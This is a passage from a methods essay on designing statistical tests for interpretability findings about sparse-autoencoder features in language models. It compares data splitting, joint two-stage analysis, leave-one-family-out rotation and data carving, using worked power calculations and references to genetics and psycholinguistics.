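Many researchers object that strict protocols suit mature fields, where people already know what to measure. Interpretability researchers often don't. The preregistered measure in *HiPACE* had a flaw that became apparent only when the result came out wrong, and a team that stopped there would have learned little. Even the careful protocol of *What Would Falsify It?* used a change in the explanation's full text as its primary outcome, and the edits almost never changed the text. Preregistration can't make a measure good,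 and a researcher afraid to depart from the plan may miss the most interesting thing in the data.

The usual reply is that researchers can explore freely if they label the work as exploratory and follow it with new data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, kept the failed result on record, looked for a better measure in data they were free to explore, and then tested it on families they had not scored. On this view, a protocol restricts only how researchers run the final test and when they can write "we confirmed".

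This reply is convincing when new data are easy to produce. A language model can write another thousand questions about invented people in minutes, but the number of ways a question can be unanswerable is limited. Researchers who explore on all six families have none left for a test, even if they label the work as exploratory. Readers may also overlook that label and cite an exploratory steering result as established, especially if it comes with vivid examples.

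It makes sense for researchers to decide before the study begins which families they will explore, and to leave the others alone even if they are curious about them. If they run out of unexplored families, they can still publish their finding as a hypothesis, report how many variants they tried, and leave the test to a team that has other families.

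## Dividing a fixed budget between discovery and test

Researchers can't use the same prompts to find a feature and to test it. With a fixed number of prompts, a larger test set makes the right feature harder to find because fewer prompts are left for discovery, and a smaller one makes the feature's causal role harder to confirm. The choice of prompt families in the test set also affects what a confirmation means.

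### The cost of splitting one family

Suppose the researchers in the invented study have 296 matched pairs, all about invented people. One of the 16,384 features has a real effect, whose mean is 0.3 times its standard deviation across pairs. The others have no effect, and the noise is independent across features and pairs.

One design tests every feature on all 296 pairs. Running so many tests requires a stricter cut-off for each. The Bonferroni correction sets this cut-off by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

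1. Each two-sided test uses a level of 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, so a standard score must exceed 4.67 in size.
2. The real feature's expected score is 0.3 × √296 = 5.16.
3. Its actual score varies around 5.16 with a standard deviation of 1, so it passes with probability Φ(5.16 − 4.67), or about 69%.

The other design ranks the features on 148 pairs and tests the top ten on the remaining 148.

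1. The real feature's expected score on each half is 0.3 × √148 = 3.65.
2. The tenth-largest chance score is typically about 3.44 in size, so the real feature makes the top ten with probability Φ(3.65 − 3.44), or about 58%.
3. With ten tests, each uses a level of 0.005 and a cut-off of 2.81. The real feature passes with probability Φ(3.65 − 2.81), or about 80%.
4. Both have to happen, which gives 0.583 × 0.800, or about 47%.

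Splitting therefore costs 22 percentage points of power. The length of the shortlist makes little difference unless it is very short (each entry is rounded separately):

| Features on the shortlist | Real feature is on it | Real feature then passes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 95% | 31% |
| 10 | 58% | 80% | 47% |
| 30 | 70% | 69% | 49% |
| 100 | 82% | 57% | 46% |

Ranking on 60% of the pairs instead of half raises the power for ten features to only 48%. Predicting the sign of the effect from the first half and testing only for that sign raises the power to 50%.

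The 69% is also a somewhat low estimate of the power, because Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when features are correlated. If the 16,384 features moved in groups of ten, there would be about 1,638 independent tests, the cut-off would fall to 4.17, and the power would rise to 84%. Researchers can find the right cut-off for their own SAE by swapping labels at random and rerunning the ranking, as described earlier.

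### What the split buys

If the claim is only about invented people, testing every candidate feature on all the pairs is the better design. Splitting the pairs is worthwhile when the 148 test pairs come from other families. If the real feature has the same effect in those families, the power is still 47%.

But a feature that responds only to unfamiliar names might have an effect of 0.3 on invented people and none elsewhere. Under the first design, this feature counts as a discovery 69% of the time, and more pairs about invented people would push that figure towards 100%. Under the second design, it makes the shortlist 58% of the time but then has only a 0.5% probability of passing the second stage, by chance, so it gets through both stages about 0.3% of the time.

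A split also gives a better estimate of the effect's size. Bonferroni correction limits how often researchers make a false claim, but it doesn't correct the estimated effect of the feature they select. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a set of candidates, one with a true mean of 4 and the rest with true means of zero. They computed a Bonferroni-corrected 90% interval for whichever candidate scored highest. These intervals contained the winner's true mean 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a candidate with a true mean of zero won.

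In the SAE example, the distortion is small. When the real feature passes the test that uses all 296 pairs, its estimated effect averages 0.33 instead of 0.30. An estimate from fresh pairs doesn't have this bias, as long as the researchers report it whether or not the feature passes.

### Two-stage studies in genetics

Geneticists searching for DNA variants linked to a disease have the same problem on a larger scale, with hundreds of thousands of variants and a limited number of patients. They often test every variant on part of the sample, then test the most promising ones on the rest. The standard analysis used to treat the second stage as a replication and judge significance from its data alone. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (Skol, Scott and Abecasis, 2006) showed that combining the data from both stages almost always gives more power, even though it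 requires a stricter significance cut-off.

Joint analysis gains power by using the strength of each first-stage result, not just whether it made the shortlist. In the SAE example, the researchers would shortlist ten features on the first half, compute their scores on all 296 pairs, and apply the cut-off of 4.67 for 16,384 tests. This raises the power from 47% to about 51%. With a shortlist of 100, it rises from 46% to 64%, close to the 69% from testing everything. Skol and colleagues recommend joint analysis especially when the first stage uses at least 30% of the samples and at least 1% of the variants (here, 164 features) go on to the second.

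Geneticists adopted two-stage designs to save money. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with 500,000 variants in which the best design tested 30% of the sample in the first stage, carried about 1,850 variants forward, and cost 40% as much as an equally powerful single-stage study. For SAE features, the saving depends on how the features are scored. If the score uses only activations, a shortlist saves almost no compute, because one run of the model gives the activations of all the features at once. A shortlist is essential when scoring by ablation, since ablating every feature on all 296 pairs would take 4.8 million edited pairs.

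However, joint analysis can't support a claim about new families. If the first stage uses invented people and the second uses equations, a large effect on invented people can carry the combined score past the cut-off even if the effect on equations is zero. In genetics, Thomas and colleagues similarly describe the two-stage design as a more efficient way to discover associations, not as discovery followed by replication. An independent study of a similar population should come next, and then studies of whether the association holds in other populations.

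### Cox's calculation

The statistician David Cox worked out the cost of splitting in 1975 for a case much like the SAE example, in which one of $m$ candidates has a real effect. Researchers use a share $p$ of the data to pick the candidate with the highest score and test only that one on the rest. Vovk (2020), in *A note on data splitting with e-values*, gives Cox's formula for the chance of both picking the right candidate and confirming it:

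$$\Phi\big(\Delta\sqrt{1-p}-k_\alpha\big)\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi(v)^{m-1}\,\varphi\big(v-\Delta\sqrt{p}\big)\,dv .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the real candidate's expected score on all the data, $k_\alpha$ is the cut-off for the test, and $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution. The first factor is the power of the test, and the integral is the probability that the real candidate's score, $v$, is higher than all $m-1$ others.

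With ten candidates and $\Delta = 4$, Cox's results were as follows.

| Level of the test | 20% used for picking | 40% | 60% | Corrected test on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 79% | 82% | 95% |
| 1% | 54% | 64% | 53% | 82% |

The best share of the budget to spend on discovery falls from 60% to 40% when the test is stricter, because a strict test needs more data. Vovk summarises Cox's finding as an efficiency of about 80% for splitting. In the SAE example, splitting keeps only 68% of the power (47/69), even with ten features on the shortlist, mainly because picking one feature out of 16,384 takes more data than picking one out of ten.

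Cox also recognised that, with random splits, two people who analyse the same data in the same way can get different answers. Vovk split each of several simulated data sets 100 times and found that, for effects of moderate size, statistical significance depended heavily on the split. Researchers who split by family have a similar problem, since they might find a different feature if they started from missing attachments instead of invented people.

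### Families as a sample

The calculations so far have treated every test pair as independent evidence. For a claim about kinds of unanswerable question in general, the families are also a sample of those kinds. Effects below are reductions in the log-odds of declining, so a larger number means a stronger effect in the predicted direction.

Suppose a feature's true effect varies from family to family with a standard deviation of $\sigma_f$, and from item to item within a family with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. With $K$ families of $n$ items each, the variance of the average measured effect is

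$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Kn}.$$

More items per family reduce only the second term. With $\sigma_f = 0.3$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, the standard errors are:

| Families | Items in each | Total items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.138 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 0.105 |

Doubling the number of items barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.134 with unlimited items. Spreading the original 500 items over ten families reduces the standard error by a quarter.

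New families take more work than new items. If a new family costs $c_f$ and a new item costs $c_i$, the number of items per family that gives the smallest variance for a given budget is

$$n = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_f}\sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_i}} .$$

If adding a family takes as much work as adding 100 items, this gives about 33 items per family. Seven families of 33 items then take slightly less work than five families of 100, and reduce the standard error from 0.141 to 0.131.

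### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language argued about this issue for a long time. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised the usual way of analysing experiments on words and sentences, which allowed for differences between the people tested but not between the words. He called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". For example, researchers might find that people read twenty particular nouns faster than twenty particular verbs, and conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general. The Psychonomic Society's *Putting p's into lmer* explains that researchers wanted to know about a population of stimuli, but their analysis covered only the sample they had tested. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that language materials usually have to be a sample, because there are too many possible words and sentences to list.

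In simulations by Forster and Dickinson in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that ignored one source of variation exceeded their intended false-positive rate by a factor of at least ten in extreme cases. The five families of 100 are such a case. Ignoring the differences between families gives a standard error of $1/\sqrt{500} = 0.045$, less than a third of the correct value. A feature whose effect averages zero over all kinds of unanswerable question would then appear significant in about 54% of studies, instead of 5%.

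To avoid this, researchers can average the items within each family and analyse the five averages. In the invented results given earlier, the effects were 0.85, 0.52, 0.71, −0.44 and 0.58, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.23. Five numbers estimate the spread only roughly, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, from −0.19 to 1.08. Although four of the families passed individually, the interval includes zero, so researchers can't conclude that the average effect across kinds of unanswerable question in general differs from zero.

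A sign test is simpler. If the effect in a randomly chosen family were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all five would have the predicted sign would be $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, or about 3%. This is a one-sided p-value, so it requires predicting the sign in advance. Four out of five gives a p-value of 6/32, or about 19%, which is weak evidence. With three families, the p-value can't be lower than 1/8, even if all three agree with the prediction.

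Testing more candidates greatly reduces the power of these tests. If the researchers test five features, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 1% for each, which the sign test can't produce with fewer than seven families. A test on the family averages also loses power. If the true average effect is 0.4, with $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_e$ as before, a one-sided test at the 5% level on five families of 100 items has 75% power for one candidate, but correcting for five candidates reduces this to 35%. When the claim is about families in general, it makes sense to use the discovery and tuning data to choose a single candidate before the test.

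### When the named families are enough

Some claims are only about particular families, so those families don't need to be treated as a sample. For example, a company might use a model only to answer questions about passages and to summarise attachments. If it wants to know whether ablating a feature would make the model answer when it shouldn't, those two families are the whole population of interest. The relevant uncertainty then comes only from the items, and adding items reduces it. For a claim of this kind about five families of 100 items each, the standard error of 0.045 would be correct.

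The named families are also enough when one result settles the question. The reversal on missing attachments ruled out the general claim, and if ablating a feature has an effect on the equations, that can be enough to show that the feature responds to more than unfamiliar names.

The variance formula also assumes that the families are roughly a random sample of the population, but the five in the invented study are not. If they are too similar to one another, the estimate of $\sigma_f$ will be too small and the interval too narrow, and no formula corrects for this.

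### Rotating the held-out family

With only six families, using each for just one purpose seems wasteful. Leave-one-family-out rotation uses every family for both discovery and testing. Researchers search for a feature on five families, test it on the sixth, and repeat until each family has been the test family once.

However, each search may choose a different feature. Suppose the six searches choose four different features, and five of the six tests succeed. The researchers have tested the discovery procedure, but they haven't tested any of the four features on all six families. They can report that a feature found by searching five families worked on the sixth in five cases out of six. This is useful to someone who plans to run the same search on other families or models, but it doesn't show that any one feature has a general effect.

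Such disagreement is quite likely, given that Heindrich and colleagues found different features at one layer when they searched different datasets. If the researchers then choose a final feature by searching all six families together, they will have no held-out family left to test it on.

If all six searches choose the same feature, each test is still valid for its own search, but the six tests are not independent and together are not equivalent to a test on six new families. Each family's result was also used to choose the feature in the other five searches, and the six "held-out" effects are the same numbers that would have put the feature at the top of a search on all six families.

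Vovk's solution for random splits is one way to combine the results. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence. If there is no effect, its expected value is at most 1, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when they come from overlapping data, so researchers could compute one for each of the six searches and average them. A large average would be evidence against the hypothesis that none of the chosen features has an effect on its left-out family, but it would not identify a feature that works on all the families.

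### Data carving

Splitting the data means using the first part only to choose the feature. This wastes information when the choice is obvious, because most of the evidence for the feature was not needed to select it. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) proposes data carving, which selects on the first part but tests on both, after correcting for the selection.

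Their simplest example has two measurements, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, of the same quantity $\mu$, each with a standard deviation of 1. Researchers test $\mu$ only if $Y_1$ is above 3. Splitting uses $Y_2$ alone for the test, while carving uses the sum $Y_1+Y_2$ and compares it with its distribution given that $Y_1$ exceeded 3. If $\mu$ is far above 3, $Y_1$ would almost always have passed, so the correction is tiny and the interval from splitting is about 41% longer than the one from carving. If $\mu$ is far below 3, a $Y_1$ that passed is almost certainly just above 3 regardless of the exact value of $\mu$, so it adds almost no information.

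Fithian and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated regression with 100 observations and 200 possible predictors, seven of them real. Power in this table is the chance of confirming a real predictor, given that the first stage selected all seven.

| Observations used for selection | All seven selected | Power with splitting | Power with carving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 93% | 99% |
| 75 | 68% | 47% | 97% |
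| 100 | 99% | – | 80% |

Carving lets researchers use more of the data for selection and still keep most of the test's power. Holding back one observation from selection raised power from 80% to 86%, and holding back two raised it to 91%. Fithian and colleagues could not explain this increase. They also prove that for almost any test based on splitting, a better test exists that uses all the data.

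In the example with 296 pairs, carving would raise the power only from 47% to about 51%. The real feature's expected score of 3.65 is barely above the typical cut-off of 3.44, so selection uses up most of the evidence from the first half. Carving is also harder to carry out, because the correction requires an exact description of the selection rule. It can't account for a researcher who picked an interesting feature after looking through the top ones. Neufeld and colleagues note that ready-made software is generally unavailable. *Carving model-free inference* (2018) covers the case closest to a shortlist, in which researchers report only the largest effects.

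Carving has a more basic limitation when the test data come from new families, because it assumes that both parts of the data measure the same quantity. Suppose ablating a name feature has an effect of 1.25 on 100 questions about invented people and none on 500 questions from the other five families. On invented people its score is about 12.5, which is so far above any cut-off that the correction for selection is negligible. The average effect over all 600 questions is 0.21, with a standard error of 0.04 if the families are treated as fixed. The carved test would find strong evidence of an effect, even though there is none in the new families. To carve across families, researchers would have to assume that the effect transfers, which is what they want to test.

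Carving is appropriate when discovery and test use the same families. The researchers could select a feature on half of the items from all six families, then use carving to estimate its average effect on those families.

### Four designs for six families

Suppose the invented study has 600 items in total across its six families. For the table, also suppose that a general feature has an average effect of 0.4, with $\sigma_f = 0.3$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, and that no other feature has an effect in any family. The researchers test only the top-ranked feature, with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

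| Design | General feature ranks first | It then passes | Both | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family for discovery, five for test, 100 items each | 50% | 75% | 38% | This feature has an effect, on average, on kinds of unanswerable question beyond the one used to find it |
| The same, with 300 discovery items and 60 in each test family | 71% | 73% | 52% | The same |
| Three families for discovery, three for test, 100 items each | 82% | 43% | 35% | The same, beyond the three used to find it |
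| Leave-one-family-out rotation | 94% in each search | 77% on each left-out family | 73% per family | The search tends to find features that work on a family it did not use |
| Selection on half the items from all six, then carving | 89% | Over 99% | 89% | This feature has an effect, on average, on new items from these six families |

The designs test different claims, so the one with the highest power isn't necessarily the best. Carving has high power because it tests the claim that is easiest to support. The rotation figures are for tests on one named family at a time, so they can't be compared directly with the first three rows, which are for tests of the average over a population of families.

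Among the designs that support a claim about new families, the best gives the discovery family more items than each test family. Moving 200 items from the test families to the discovery family raises power from 38% to 52%. Every item helps the search distinguish the general feature from 16,383 others, whereas the test depends mostly on the number of families.

However, the table leaves out features that respond to a cue, which are a bigger problem when searching only one family. If a name feature has an effect of 1.25 on invented people, it will usually rank above a general feature with an effect of 0.4, however many items the researchers add. In a search on invented people, equations and false presuppositions, the name feature's average effect would be 0.42, about the same as the general feature's. Requiring an effect in all three families, as Ferrando and colleagues did with their four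 types of entity, would eliminate the name feature. Searching three families therefore produces better candidates when strong cues are likely, but testing on the remaining three is a much weaker test.

With six families, the researchers cannot both find a general feature reliably and test it well on new families, whatever design they use. They would have to narrow the claim or collect more families.

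### Choosing a split

Researchers should first decide what they hope to claim. If they want the claim to generalize beyond the discovery data, the test has to use new units of the kind it generalizes over, whether items or families. They should reserve enough of those units for adequate power and use the rest of the budget for discovery.

- **A claim about new items from one family:** Test every feature on all the items and correct for the number of tests, or use a two-stage joint analysis if ablating every feature is too expensive. A separate set of items is still useful for an unbiased estimate.
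- **A claim about several named families:** Put items from every named family on both sides of the split. Use carving if the selection rule is simple enough to write down exactly, and ordinary splitting if it isn't.
- **A claim that one feature's effect extends to new families:** Use one family for discovery, or two or three if strong cues are likely, and give discovery more items per family. Reserve at least five families for the test, preferably ten, and take one candidate into it.
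- **A claim about a method for finding features:** Rotate the held-out family and report how often the method succeeds, along with how often it chose the same feature.
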